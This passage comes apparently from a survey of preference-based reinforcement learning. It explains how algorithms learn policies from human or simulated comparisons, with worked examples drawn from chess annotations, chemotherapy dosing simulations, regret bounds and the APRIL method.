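A utility function can require fewer answers than any of these figures, because it generalises. Suppose the robot arm's two features, arrival and jerks, fully determine the evaluator's preferences, and arrival counts in a trajectory's favour. The order of all 20 trajectories then depends only on the ratio of the two weights. Each of the 190 pairs switches order at no more than one value of that ratio, so there are at most 191 possible orders, and eight well-chosen answers are enough to tell them apart ($2^8=256$). This saving depends entirely on the assumption about the features. If the evaluator also cares about speed, the eight answers may point to a single ranking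 that is wrong.

Wirth and colleagues divide methods of generating queries into exhaustive, greedy and interleaved ones. In exhaustive methods, the evaluator judges every trajectory, in principle against every other. These methods suit cases where comparisons take little effort.

Greedy methods fully optimise the current objective, which may include a bonus for informative behaviour, before submitting a trajectory to the evaluator. This takes few queries but a lot of simulation. If each optimisation takes 1,000 rollouts, 20 queries require 20,000 rollouts. Much of the early simulation is wasted because the first estimates of the evaluator's preferences are poor, so the algorithm refines behaviour that one more answer would have ruled out.

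Interleaved methods stop the optimisation early, obtain a new comparison, update the objective and then resume optimising. The designer can set the ratio of rollouts to queries to suit the task. A high ratio suits a simulation that runs overnight on a spare computer. On a physical robot, where each run takes half a minute and wears out the joints, it may be better to query the evaluator more often than to run more rollouts. The query criterion determines which pair of the available trajectories the evaluator compares, and when the survey appeared nobody had compared the existing criteria exhaustively.

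### Optimising the policy

Direct policy search treats the policy as a list of adjustable numbers, or parameters. It tries different settings, measures how well each does and moves towards the better ones. It does not need the Markov property, so it also works with return-based utilities and with criteria that depend on the whole history. Because it ignores the order of events within a trajectory, it needs many rollouts, and Wirth and colleagues consider it practical only up to roughly a hundred parameters.

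Value-based reinforcement learning uses that order. It uses a reward-based utility to estimate how much future utility to expect in each situation, changes the policy to favour actions expected to lead to more utility, and repeats the two steps. In principle this takes fewer rollouts, because every step of a trajectory contributes information. But the estimates are approximate, and their errors can compound until learning becomes unstable. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that comparisons add another difficulty, because new answers keep changing the utility function while the agent is still learning to maximise it, so the agent is in effect training in a changing environment.

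Planning computes a sequence of actions in advance. A planner uses the transition model to predict where each action will lead and searches for the sequence with the highest utility. It needs no trial and error on the real system, but any flaw in the model carries over to its plans. If a simulated gripper never slips, the planner may choose a swing fast enough to throw the glass. Some planners are guaranteed to find a workable path but not a good one, while others come with guarantees on quality.

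### Whether the algorithm needs a transition model

Methods that need a "model" of the environment can require different things. In a board game, the rules give the algorithm an exact transition model. Some methods need only a simulator, but it must be able to start from any chosen state. For example, an algorithm that compares two actions by their consequences has to return to the same situation to try each one, which is easy in software and often impossible with a physical robot.

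If no model is available, the algorithm can try to learn one from observed transitions. This can take a lot of data, particularly for continuous movement, and errors in the learned model often make the policy worse. Model-free methods skip this step but need a lot of experience, and most of those in the 2017 survey could not reuse old samples after the policy had changed.

Direct policy search is model-free in principle, because it only has to run each policy and observe the result, but researchers often assume a simulator. Ten thousand 30-second runs would take a real robot more than 83 hours, not counting the time to reset everything between runs.

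## Judging single actions and states in policy iteration and chess

An algorithm that learns from judgements of single actions or states has little left to work out, provided that the consequences of each step can be predicted. In preference-based approximate policy iteration, which Fürnkranz and colleagues published in full in 2012, a simulator makes these predictions. In the chess studies of Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz, strong players had already made them in their notes on old games.

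### Ranking actions by votes

Policy iteration alternates between testing the current policy and improving it. The preference-based version starts from a random policy and repeats these steps:

1. Sample a set of states.
2. In each state, try every available action in the simulator. After that first action, the current policy takes over until the run ends. Repeat this several times, because chance affects the outcome.
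3. Compare the rollouts for each pair of actions. If a statistical test finds one action better, record that preference. Otherwise record nothing.
4. For each pair of actions, train a classifier that predicts the better one from the state.
5. Let the classifiers vote. The new policy always takes the action with the most votes.

Researchers call the task in the last two steps label ranking, because the program learns to order a fixed set of labels (here the actions) for each new object (here the state). Each classifier splits one vote between its two actions. Suppose a cart is balancing a pole that is tipping to the right, and it can push left, do nothing or push right. The classifiers give "left" 0.3 of the vote against "nothing" and 0.1 against "right", and they give "nothing" 0.2 against "right". The totals are 0.4 for left, 0.9 for nothing and 1.7 for right, so the cart pushes right. The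 ranking also supplies a second choice, which could help the agent explore.

The algorithm is a variant of one by Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr from 2003, which learns only from states where a single action is significantly better than all the others. If two of nine actions are equally good and clearly better than the other seven, the 2003 algorithm discards the state.

### Who answers 3,000 questions

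With 100 states, 3 actions and 10 rollouts for each action in each state, one iteration takes $100\cdot 3\cdot 10=3{,}000$ rollouts, which a computer can manage. If a rollout lasts at most 1,500 steps, as in the pole-balancing experiment below, an iteration needs at most 4.5 million simulated steps.

This is far too many comparisons for a person. Three actions make three pairs, so if she compares ten pairs of rollouts for each pair of actions, she has 3,000 comparisons to make. At 19 seconds each, the average in the vibration study, that takes almost 16 hours. She has to make a new set of comparisons at the next iteration, because each answer was about an action followed by the old policy. Wirth's 2017 dissertation criticises the algorithm for discarding its training data at every update.

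An expert could instead judge the actions directly, which would take 300 answers, one for each pair of actions in each state. If she assumes that good decisions follow each action, her answers also remain valid when the policy changes. But she then has to predict what would follow each action without the simulator. The realistic source of preferences is a program that compares rollouts by a known reward or a fixed rule, and both of the 2012 case studies used one.

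### Two case studies without a human evaluator

The first study used two standard control problems. In one, a cart had to keep a pole upright for more than 1,000 steps of 0.1 seconds each. In the other, a car had to get out of a steep valley in fewer than 75 steps by rocking back and forth to gain momentum. Fürnkranz and colleagues divided the available force into 3, 5, 9 or 17 levels and ran each version 750 times, with 75 combinations of settings. A simulated teacher preferred one action to another if its average reward was significantly higher.

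The table shows how much each algorithm learned from its rollouts. "Best action only" is the 2003 method.

| Task and number of actions | States used, best action only | States used, all preferences | Pairs used, best action only | Pairs used, all preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, 3 | 59% | 74% | 39% | 63% |
| Pole, 9 | 27% | 78% | 6% | 54% |
| Car, 3 | 32% | 45% | 21% | 35% |
| Car, 9 | 15% | 54% | 3% | 28% |

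As the number of actions grew, the older method found a good policy less often, while the preference-based method's best success rate hardly changed. The additional training data required no extra simulation. With nine actions, the test found no clear difference in 46% of the pairs for the pole and 72% for the car (last column). A person asked to judge these pairs would spend much of their time on questions that have no useful answer.

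The researchers also tried comparing only two randomly chosen actions in each state. For the same number of preferences, this worked about as well as comparing all the actions, but it took more simulation. Trying five actions in one state can yield ten preferences, whereas the same number of rollouts used on two actions per state yields two or three.

The second study did without numeric rewards. It used the cancer simulation mentioned earlier, in which a policy sets the dose of chemotherapy each month for six months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but makes the treatment more toxic, and both a large tumour and high toxicity raise the risk of death. The original reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores, one of them the −60 for a death. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced it with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment:

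- A course that the patient survives beats one that the patient does not.
- If the patient dies in both, they are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one beats the other only if it is no worse in either peak toxicity or final tumour size, and better in at least one.

For each pair of doses, the program compared ten pairs of rollouts and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often. Incomparable pairs produced less training data. The study trained on 1,000 simulated patients and four dose levels, which make six pairs. Even with one state per patient, that comes to 60,000 comparisons per iteration.

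On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy had a significantly lower death rate than random dosing or any of the four fixed doses. Doctors answered no queries, and the only human input was the rule, which someone had to write only once. "Survival first" is also easier to defend than a reward of −60. The rule is still crude, because it treats a death in the first month and a death in the sixth as incomparable.

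### Getting several action preferences from one comparison

The 2012 algorithm runs a whole trajectory but keeps only a judgement of its first action. In *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback*, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013) tried to get more information from the different actions that two trajectories take in the states they share.

Wirth's dissertation gives the calculation. Suppose the trajectories have $K$ states in common. In some of these, which the dissertation calls decisive, the winning trajectory took the better action. Before the evaluator answers, each common state has an even chance of being decisive, and the method assumes that a trajectory's chance of winning equals its share of decisive states. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the winner's action $a$ in a common state $s$ was better than the loser's action $a'$:

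$$\Pr(a\succ a'\mid s,\ \tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{K+1}{2K}$$

With two common states, for example, 0, 1 or 2 of them are decisive with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the corresponding chances of winning are 0, 1/2 and 1. Given that the trajectory won, one and two decisive states are equally likely, so the probability that a given state is decisive is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 1=\tfrac34$. With ten common states this probability falls to 0.55, so one comparison yields ten action preferences that are each barely better than a coin toss.

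Many of these judgements of single actions will be wrong. The formula gives every common state the same credit, so if one blunder in ten actions decided the outcome, the loser's nine good actions are marked down too. The method also assumes that the agent acts optimally outside the common states. Early in training it does not, so the preference may be due to a part of the trajectory that the calculation ignores.

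To get more information from each comparison, *EPMC* (2013), a companion paper, assumes that every step earns roughly the same reward, as in a race to a goal. It then uses the lengths of the trajectories to estimate how much better one action was. The dissertation tested what happens when this assumption is false, in a small grid world with an average cost of 10 per step. The learned policy was 4.3% worse than the best one when the standard deviation of the costs was 1, and 16.4% worse when it was 3.33.

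The newer methods needed far fewer comparisons. With ten states, three actions and ten rollouts, the 2012 algorithm needs 300 comparisons per iteration. On the pole and car tasks, the newer methods had finished learning by the time the older one would have completed one iteration. The version that assumes equal rewards could update its policy after every comparison. The version without that assumption needed 15 comparisons per update for the pole and 45 for a two-part pendulum that has to swing itself up.

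Updating more often reduces the number of comparisons needed but requires more simulation. Two new trajectories give only one comparison, while ten give 45, so frequent updates yield fewer comparisons per trajectory. In most of the experiments, however, the algorithm learned more from each comparison when it updated sooner. A simulated teacher answered all the queries, and Wirth chose the settings by trying 1,000 combinations. A human evaluator would have had to give a new set of answers for each combination, and the reported counts don't include the answers used in this search.

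### Harvesting judgements from chess games

Chess players have published notes on games for centuries. They use standard symbols to grade moves from "??" (very poor) to "!!" (very good), and positions from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. The two scales are not interchangeable, because the only move that avoids immediate defeat may earn "!!" and still leave a bad position.

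*First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2012) turned such symbols into preferences. Its database held more than 5 million games, of which 86,767 had annotations, covering 1.67 million moves. A preference requires symbols on two different moves in the same position, so most of the annotated moves were no use on their own, and the database yielded 190,143 clear preferences.

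The researchers learned a score for positions by playing out both moves and comparing the results. The position right after a move can be misleading, for instance when a player has just given up a piece and is about to win one back. A chess program therefore searched ahead from each position until the exchanges were over, and the researchers compared the quiet positions it reached. The utility function was a weighted sum of 16 features from the open-source program Cuckoo, such as material difference and king safety.

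The learned weights agreed with 65% of the annotators' preferences, about as many as Cuckoo's hand-made weights (66%). A small neural network reached 69%, so a weighted sum was probably too simple. But Cuckoo played much worse with the learned weights than with its own. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, it scored 2,966 with its own weights, 2,332 with random weights, and roughly 2,520 to 2,640 with learned weights, mostly improving with more data. Even against the best learned version, about 330 Elo points lower, Cuckoo with its own weights could expect to win about 87% of the game points.

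*On Learning From Game Annotations* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2015) continued this work. According to Wirth's dissertation, which has a chapter based on the paper, the position symbols gave many more preferences because any two positions with different symbols form a pair. Wirth and Fürnkranz compared positions only within the same game, since one annotator's "decisive" advantage may be another's "moderate" one. The learned weights still did not quite match the hand-made ones in play.

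The dissertation calls noise the most substantial problem in learning from human preferences. It addresses this with a sigmoid loss, which levels off for large errors, so one careless symbol cannot change the weights very much. Such details can matter a good deal, as *Preference learning for move prediction and evaluation function approximation in Othello* reports that the exact way of applying preference learning was critical to high performance in that game.

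Turning the scores into a policy was easy because the rules of chess are an exact transition model. Each legal move leads to one known position, so the program can score each position it could reach and pick the move that leads to the best one. Cuckoo's search does this many moves deep. Nobody had to train a policy by trial and error, as they would for a robot whose movements have uncertain effects.

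### What harvested annotations cost

The researchers didn't have to ask anyone for judgements because they used annotations that other people had already made for their own reasons. The annotators were often grandmasters working without time limits, free to consult books, colleagues and computers. If each of the 1.67 million annotated moves took only a minute, the annotations took nearly 28,000 hours of expert work, which is too much to commission for a single experiment. Few fields have such an archive, since most records show what someone did but not which alternatives they thought were worse.

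An algorithm that learns from an archive also can't request new comparisons. Two of the 16 features, one about castling and one about bishops, were equal in 84.6% and 99.7% of the training pairs, respectively. Only about 570 pairs therefore carried information about the bishop feature, and Wirth and Fürnkranz suspect that this is why its weight was unstable. An algorithm with access to an evaluator could have asked about positions that differ in that feature.

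### When to ask about single steps

Single actions are easier to judge when the horizon is short. The cancer simulation has six decisions with four options each, and a specialist can reasonably think through what a higher dose this month will mean for the next. But a push on the cart lasts a tenth of a second and the following pushes can undo it, so hardly anyone could say whether a slightly weaker push would have been better.

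Even with a short horizon, the evaluator has to understand the task. The car in the valley often has to drive away from the exit to gain momentum. Someone who judges each action by whether it brings the car closer to the exit will misjudge these moves every time, and collecting more of her answers won't help because her errors are systematic. Showing her the whole run is safer for such tasks. A grandmaster can judge single moves more reliably, since looking past a move's immediate effect is a large part of skill in chess.

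Good answers about single actions may still not be enough to find the best overall policy. Fürnkranz and colleagues left open under what conditions an algorithm can reconstruct that policy from preferences between single actions.

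## Judging whole policies, and proofs about the number of comparisons

An algorithm can avoid that difficulty by searching among whole policies. The evaluator compares runs of two policies, and her answers count directly for or against each policy, without a preference model or utility function. Two early methods worked this way, one based on Bayesian inference and the other on statistical races. The racing method came with a proof of how much sampling it needs, and later researchers sought similar proofs for the whole learning process.

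### A probability for every policy

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) infers the evaluator's ideal policy from answers to preference queries. A policy is a list of numbers $\theta$, which had between 12 and 100 entries in the experiments. The algorithm starts with a bell-shaped distribution over $\theta$ that favours small values and revises it after every answer.

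To revise it, the algorithm has to predict what an evaluator with a given ideal policy would say. Wilson and colleagues assumed that she prefers the trajectory that looks more like what her ideal policy would have done from the same starting state. The distance between two trajectories is the sum, over all time steps, of the differences between their states and actions. If $d(\tau,\theta)$ is the average distance between $\tau$ and runs of the policy $\theta$, then

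$$\Pr(\tau_1\succ\tau_2\mid\theta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\tau_2,\theta)-d(\tau_1,\theta)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid, and $\sigma$ sets how often she errs on close pairs.

Suppose $\sigma=1$ and the evaluator prefers $\tau_1$. Runs of candidate policy A are on average 2 away from $\tau_1$ and 3.5 away from $\tau_2$, so her answer has probability $\Phi(1.5)=0.93$ under A. For candidate B, the average distances are 3 and 2.5, so the probability is only $\Phi(-0.5)=0.31$. Her answer therefore triples the odds of A relative to B. Each later answer multiplies the odds again, so earlier answers still count when the algorithm moves on to new policies.

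The algorithm can't compute the resulting distribution (the posterior) from a formula, so it draws samples from it with Hybrid Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the distribution towards more probable settings. Each estimate of the slope requires new simulated runs of the candidate policy. The most probable sample becomes the final policy.

### Choosing which runs to show

Wilson and colleagues proposed two query criteria. One, query by disagreement, draws two policies from the posterior and a starting state, then estimates how far apart the policies' trajectories from that state would be. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the evaluator sees one run of each policy. Otherwise the algorithm tries another state and pair of policies. This rule also makes the evaluator's work easier, because it avoids pairs that look almost the same.

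Expected belief change generates a set of candidate queries and calculates how much each possible answer would change the posterior. Suppose two policies remain, each with probability 0.5. If one predicts "left" with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, either answer raises one policy's probability to 0.9 and lowers the other's to 0.1. If both predict "left" with probability 0.9, neither answer changes the posterior, so the query is useless. The criterion is related to information gain, which later robot studies use. Expected belief change took about ten times as much computing time as query by disagreement.

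The experiments covered four simulated tasks: a two-link robot that swings up into a handstand, the car in the valley, the cart with a pole, and a bicycle that has to stay upright. Most clips lasted only 10 steps, and the bicycle's 300 steps amounted to a few seconds of riding. For the car, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen by expected belief change. At 19 seconds per comparison, as before, the random queries would take more than two and a half hours and the chosen ones 16 minutes. Random queries often showed two nearly identical runs, since large regions of the policy space produce the same behaviour. On the handstand, however, 25 random queries were enough, and on the bicycle the selection criteria barely helped. The researchers started the bicycle only in nearly balanced states, where even random policies are easy to tell apart.

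A program answered all of these queries by measuring each run's distance from a hand-designed target policy and adding random errors, exactly as the learning algorithm assumed. The figure of 50 queries is therefore a best case.

### Racing policies against each other

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the distance function. They call one policy better than another if its runs win more than half of the comparisons. They search for good policies with an evolution strategy, an optimiser that proposes random variations on the best candidates so far. In each generation it proposes seven policies, and a race picks the best three as the basis for the next seven. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, had developed such races for numeric rewards.

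In each round of a race, every policy still in contention produces one more run, and the algorithm updates the share of comparisons that each policy wins against each rival. The Hoeffding bound, a standard result on averages of random quantities, limits how far an observed share can be from the true one. With $K$ policies, at most $n_{\max}$ runs each and an allowed error probability $\delta$, the margin after $n$ runs is

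$$c=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2K^2n_{\max}}{\delta}}.$$

The algorithm treats the pair as decided once the observed share differs from one half by more than $c$. It drops a policy when enough other policies are certain to rank above it.

When a policy beats another by winning more than half the time, policies can beat each other in a cycle, as in the earlier example of three policies. The race therefore ranks policies by how many rivals each one beats. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that this ranking puts the Smith set on top. The Smith set is the smallest group of policies whose members all beat every policy outside the group. If three policies beat each other in a cycle and all beat a fourth, the three form the Smith set.

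Deciding which of two policies is better can take many runs. With the settings from their main experiment ($K=7$, $\delta=0.2$, at most 100 runs), the margin after 100 runs is 0.23, so a policy has to win about 73% of its comparisons before the pair counts as decided. (The implementation used refinements that narrow the margin somewhat.) The algorithm also compares every run of one policy with every run of the other. If no pair is decided early, seven policies with 100 runs each require 210,000 comparisons in a single generation, or more than 1,100 hours at 19 seconds each. A human evaluator wouldn't need to make most of these, because comparing each run with only one run of the other policy gives the same Hoeffding guarantee with 2,100 comparisons, or about 11 hours. The answers can't be reused in the next generation, which consists of new policies.

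Busa-Fekete and colleagues used the cancer simulation and the automatic rule described earlier. The race counts an incomparable pair as half a win for each side. If 80% of simulated patients die, both patients die in 64% of the pairs, and those pairs are incomparable. In the original simulation, the preference-based methods achieved better survival than the reward-based ones during the first 4,000 training runs. When the researchers changed the simulation so that more patients survived, the preference-based methods kept more patients alive than all the others, but scored no better than random or fixed doses on the original reward. This suggests that the reward did not capture the real objective.

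The proof of correctness covers only one race. Busa-Fekete and colleagues left open whether the sequence of races converges on a good policy. They also suspected that requiring near certainty in each race is wasteful, since a later generation can correct a mistake.

### Regret and query complexity

Theorists measure a whole learning process in two main ways. Regret adds up how much worse the agent did than the best policy while it was learning. If round $k$ compares runs of the policies $\pi_k$ and $\pi_k'$, and $V$ is a policy's expected total reward, the regret after $K$ rounds is

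$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(2V^*-V^{\pi_k}-V^{\pi_k'}\bigr).$$

If the best policy averages 10 and the two being compared average 6 and 8, their shortfalls are 4 and 2, so the round adds 6 to the regret. Some definitions halve this sum. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $K$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Simple regret counts only the shortfall of the policy chosen at the end.

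Query complexity is the number of comparisons an algorithm needs to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. It measures the evaluation burden more closely than regret does, but regret matters more when bad runs do harm, as in a clinical trial on real patients.

### Dueling posterior sampling

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believed to be the field's first regret guarantee. Their algorithm keeps one probability distribution over the environment's transitions and another over the reward of each action in each state. In every round it samples a full set of transitions and rewards, computes the best policy for that sample, and repeats the process to get a second policy. The evaluator then compares one run of each. The two samples differ while the distributions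 are wide, which makes the agent explore, and both policies settle on the best one as the distributions narrow.

The proof assumes finitely many states $S$ and actions $A$, and a total utility that is the sum of the rewards of single steps. The probability of preferring one run must also rise in a straight line with the difference in utility. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the expected regret after $T$ time steps grows at the rate

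$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}.$$

With 6 states and 2 actions, this is about $10\sqrt{T}$, or an average loss per step of 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after a million. But the rate is asymptotic, so it holds only in the limit and gives no bound on how long the agent takes to reach it. Xu and colleagues point out that this time could grow exponentially with the length of a run, and that the sampling is slow enough to limit the method to problems with a few states.

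In simulations with at most 100 states, the algorithm clearly outperformed EPMC, which assumes equal rewards at every step, and came close to an algorithm that was given the true rewards. Simulated teachers gave all the answers. In one task, where a small nearby reward distracts the agent from a larger distant one, most versions did better with slightly noisy answers than with almost perfect ones, because the errors helped the agent leave the small reward.

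### A bound with numbers in it

Xu and colleagues gave a finite number of comparisons instead of an asymptotic rate. They assume that if one policy's expected reward exceeds another's by $\Delta$, a random run of the better policy is preferred to a random run of the other with probability at least $\tfrac12+C_0\Delta$ for some constant $C_0$. This assumption can fail, for example when one policy earns a reward of 1 in one run out of ten and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but an error-free evaluator would prefer the second in nine comparisons out of ten.

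With a simulator that can start from any state, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state it looks for the best action by comparing runs that begin with different actions and then follow the policy already found for the remaining steps. Finding that action is a standard problem called a dueling bandit, where the learner must find the best of several options from noisy comparisons. Without such a simulator, the agent first has to learn how to reach each state, so the algorithm gives it an artificial reward for getting there.

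For runs of $H$ steps, the version with a simulator needs

$$O\!\left(\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{S}{\delta}\right)$$

comparisons, and $H$ times as many simulated steps. This result also assumes that a policy beats a much worse one at least as often as it beats a slightly worse one. No algorithm can do with fewer than the order of $SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case.

The table shows how these expressions grow in the cancer problem, which has six monthly decisions and four doses. Suppose tumour size and toxicity each have five levels, giving 25 states per month, and each further measurement, such as blood pressure, also has five levels. The analysis counts the states of each month separately. The table uses $\varepsilon=0.1$, on a scale where the best possible total is 1, and $\delta=0.05$. Both expressions leave out a constant factor, taken here as 1, so the growth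 of the values is more informative than the values themselves.

| Measurements | Months | States | Upper bound on comparisons | Lower bound on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 150 | 17 million | 60,000 |
| 2 | 12 | 300 | 150 million | 120,000 |
| 3 | 6 | 750 | 104 million | 300,000 |
| 4 | 6 | 3,750 | 606 million | 1,500,000 |

Doubling the length of treatment multiplies the upper bound by almost nine, because it quadruples $H^2$ and doubles the number of states. Each additional measurement multiplies it by about six. Even 60,000 comparisons at 19 seconds each would take one person more than 300 hours.

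These are worst-case figures for a learner that treats every state as unrelated to every other. Wilson and colleagues needed only 50 answers for the car because their policy had 16 adjustable numbers, so an answer about one state also gave information about others. Researchers have to assume structure of this kind to lower the theoretical figures.

### Borrowing from ordinary reinforcement learning

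Yuanhao Wang, Qinghua Liu and Chi Jin showed in 2023 that existing reward-based algorithms can learn from preferences through an interface between the algorithm and the evaluator. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether all reward functions compatible with the earlier answers roughly agree on it. If they do, the interface returns an estimate without a new comparison. If they don't, the evaluator compares the trajectory several times with a fixed reference trajectory, and the interface estimates the difference in reward from the share of wins. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function may be, not on how many runs the algorithm needs. The method requires that the evaluator's answers follow a known function of the difference in reward and that the algorithm tolerate small errors in the rewards.

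*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm for agents that receive only a total score at the end of each run, and extends it to comparisons with the same guarantee on the amount of data needed. In theory, then, replacing scores with comparisons need not require much more data, provided that the answers follow the assumed model.

Wang, Liu and Jin also treated preferences that form cycles. For these, they look for a mixture of policies that no other policy beats more than half the time, which turns learning into a two-player game. Busa-Fekete and colleagues had already proved that such a mixture exists under fairly mild conditions. In the earlier cycle of three policies, choosing one of the three at random for each run gives such a mixture.

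### Guarantees that no computer can deliver

*Human-in-the-loop* (2022) extends the guarantees to general classes of transition and preference functions. Its algorithm keeps the set of all policies that could still be nearly optimal, and in each round runs the pair expected to be most informative. This uses comparisons efficiently, but the set is far too large to search. With 50 states and 4 actions, there are $4^{50}$ policies, or about $10^{30}$, and far more pairs.

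Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids such a search by giving each uncertain step a bonus and planning backwards from the last step. With comparisons, the uncertainty is about the difference between two whole runs. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) explain in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* that a bonus for this uncertainty depends on the complete trajectory, which the agent doesn't know while it is still choosing actions.

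Runzhe Wu and Wen Sun use randomness to explore without searching through all policies. Their algorithm adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where the estimate is less certain, and then plans as if the noisy rewards were correct. Actions with uncertain values therefore sometimes look very good, and the agent tries them. According to Pavlovic and colleagues, this was the first such algorithm for linear environments that runs efficiently, and its regret is near-optimal. In a linear environment, rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features. This is a strong assumption because the number of features required can grow with the number of states.

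Pavlovic and colleagues relaxed it. They assume only that rewards and transitions are smooth functions, in a sense defined by a Matérn kernel, a standard measure of similarity between points. After $K$ comparisons, the regret of their algorithm is of order

$$K^{\,1-\frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}},\qquad \beta=\frac{2\nu}{d}+1,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\nu$ measures smoothness and $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state and an action. The computing time grows only polynomially with $K$. The number of comparisons is another matter. For $\nu=2.5$, halving the bound on the average loss takes about 33 times as many comparisons in 2 dimensions, 4,096 times as many in 5, and a billion times as many in 10. A robot arm with seven joints already has more than 10 dimensions if its state includes the angle and speed of each joint.

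Long runs create a further difficulty in models based on the sigmoid. When one run is far better than another, the evaluator nearly always gives the same answer, so repeating the comparison adds little information about the size of the gap. The analysis measures this difficulty by the inverse of the sigmoid's slope at the largest possible difference in total reward. If each step earns at most 1, this inverse is about 150 for runs of 5 steps and 22,000 for runs of 10.

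### Starting from old answers

The algorithms so far begin with no answers at all, although in practice a collection of earlier comparisons often exists. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, use such a collection to set the initial distributions and then draw pairs of policies much as in dueling posterior sampling. Their aim is the best final policy, so they bound the simple regret. With probability at least $1-3\delta_1$, it is at most

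$$\sqrt{\frac{SAH^2\left(10\,\delta_2SH\ln\frac{2KSA}{\delta_1}+3\varepsilon^2\right)}{2K(1+L)-L}},$$

where $L=\ln(SAH/\delta_1)$ and $\delta_2$ bounds the chance that the policy learned from the old answers alone falls short of the best by more than $\varepsilon$.

This bound has no hidden constants. With 6 states, 2 actions, runs of 20 steps, $\delta_1=0.05$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, and old answers that leave a 10% chance of a worse policy, the bound is 19.9 after 1,000 new comparisons and 2.3 after 100,000. No run can earn more than 20, so the first figure guarantees almost nothing. If better old answers reduce the chance of a worse policy to 1%, the bound after 1,000 new comparisons falls to 6.3. The algorithm may well do better than its guarantee, but a designer could not use the guarantee to decide how long to employ an evaluator.

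### The evaluator in the theorems

All these results count comparisons as if each took the same effort, but comparisons tend to get harder as the algorithms learn. In dueling posterior sampling, both policies converge on the best one, so the evaluator ends up comparing two runs of almost the same policy that differ mainly by chance. She will probably take longer over such pairs than over a crash and a safe landing.

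Fatigue affects how many answers are needed as well as how long they take. The number needed to decide which of two options is better grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin, meaning how far above 50% the evaluator's chance of picking the better one is. If a fresh evaluator picks the better run 75% of the time and a tired one 60%, the margin falls from 0.25 to 0.10, and the tired evaluator has to give about six times as many answers. None of these analyses models an error rate that changes during a session.

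They also assume that errors are random and average out. Wang, Liu and Jin's interface relies on several independent answers to the same question, but a person who sees the same two videos five times in a row will probably remember her first choice and repeat it. A persistent misjudgement, such as taking the car's run-up in the valley for a mistake, does not average out either. Agnihotri and colleagues come closest to modelling a realistic evaluator. Their model has one number for how deliberately she chooses and another for how well she knows the true reward, so she can be consistently wrong, but both stay fixed however long she works.

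## APRIL and learning from a few dozen rankings

An algorithm can need far fewer answers than these guarantees require if it learns a score for behaviour and leaves most of the search to a computer. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) learned good policies for two simulated tasks from about 15 comparisons each. They had swarms of small robots in mind. A person struggles to write a reward for one robot when the goal concerns the whole swarm. She also can't demonstrate the task, because she doesn't know what each robot should do, but she can still tell which of two attempts went better.

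APRIL repeats four steps:

1. The agent shows one new behaviour.
2. The evaluator says whether it beats the best one so far.
3. The algorithm refits a utility function to all her answers.
4. It searches for the next behaviour to show, using rollouts that nobody watches.

Since the evaluator has already seen the best behaviour, she watches one new run per question instead of two. This saves viewing time but relies on her memory.

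### Two descriptions of a policy

APRIL's policies are small neural networks that turn sensor readings into actions. The search for new policies changes the networks' weights, which numbered 37 in one task and 397 in the other. The utility function scores a description of what the agent did, not the weights.

APRIL builds its description of a run from the robot's log of sensor and motor values. The algorithm compares each entry with a stored list of typical situations. If the entry differs from all of them by more than a set threshold, it joins the list. The vector $u$ then records the share of the run spent in each situation. For example, if a robot spends 70% of a run in open space, 20% beside a wall and 10% stuck in a corner, then $u=(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. This method needs no hand-designed features, but someone has to set the threshold.

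Preferences are hard to learn from the network weights because behaviour does not change smoothly with them. A tiny change in the weights can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and then travel through a different part of the maze. Conversely, swapping two hidden neurons together with their connections changes the list of weights but not the behaviour.

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a forerunner of APRIL, compared the two descriptions. A simulated robot with eight infrared sensors had to cross a maze, and a program ranked its attempts. With a utility function learned from time shares, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when no utility function filtered out unpromising policies. A utility function learned from the 121 network weights gave no speed-up.

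The 2011 method placed each new policy in a ranking of all the earlier ones, so a person would need more than 39 comparisons for the 39 demonstrations. She could need 171 even if each comparison halved the part of the ranking where the new policy might belong. APRIL reduced this to one comparison per demonstration.

Time shares also don't record the order of events. They can't represent the wish, mentioned earlier, that a robot knock before opening a door, unless knocking changes the later sensor readings.

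### Fitting the utility function

The utility of a run is the weighted sum $\langle w,u\rangle$, with one weight in $w$ for each situation. APRIL finds the weights with a ranking support vector machine (ranking SVM), which solves

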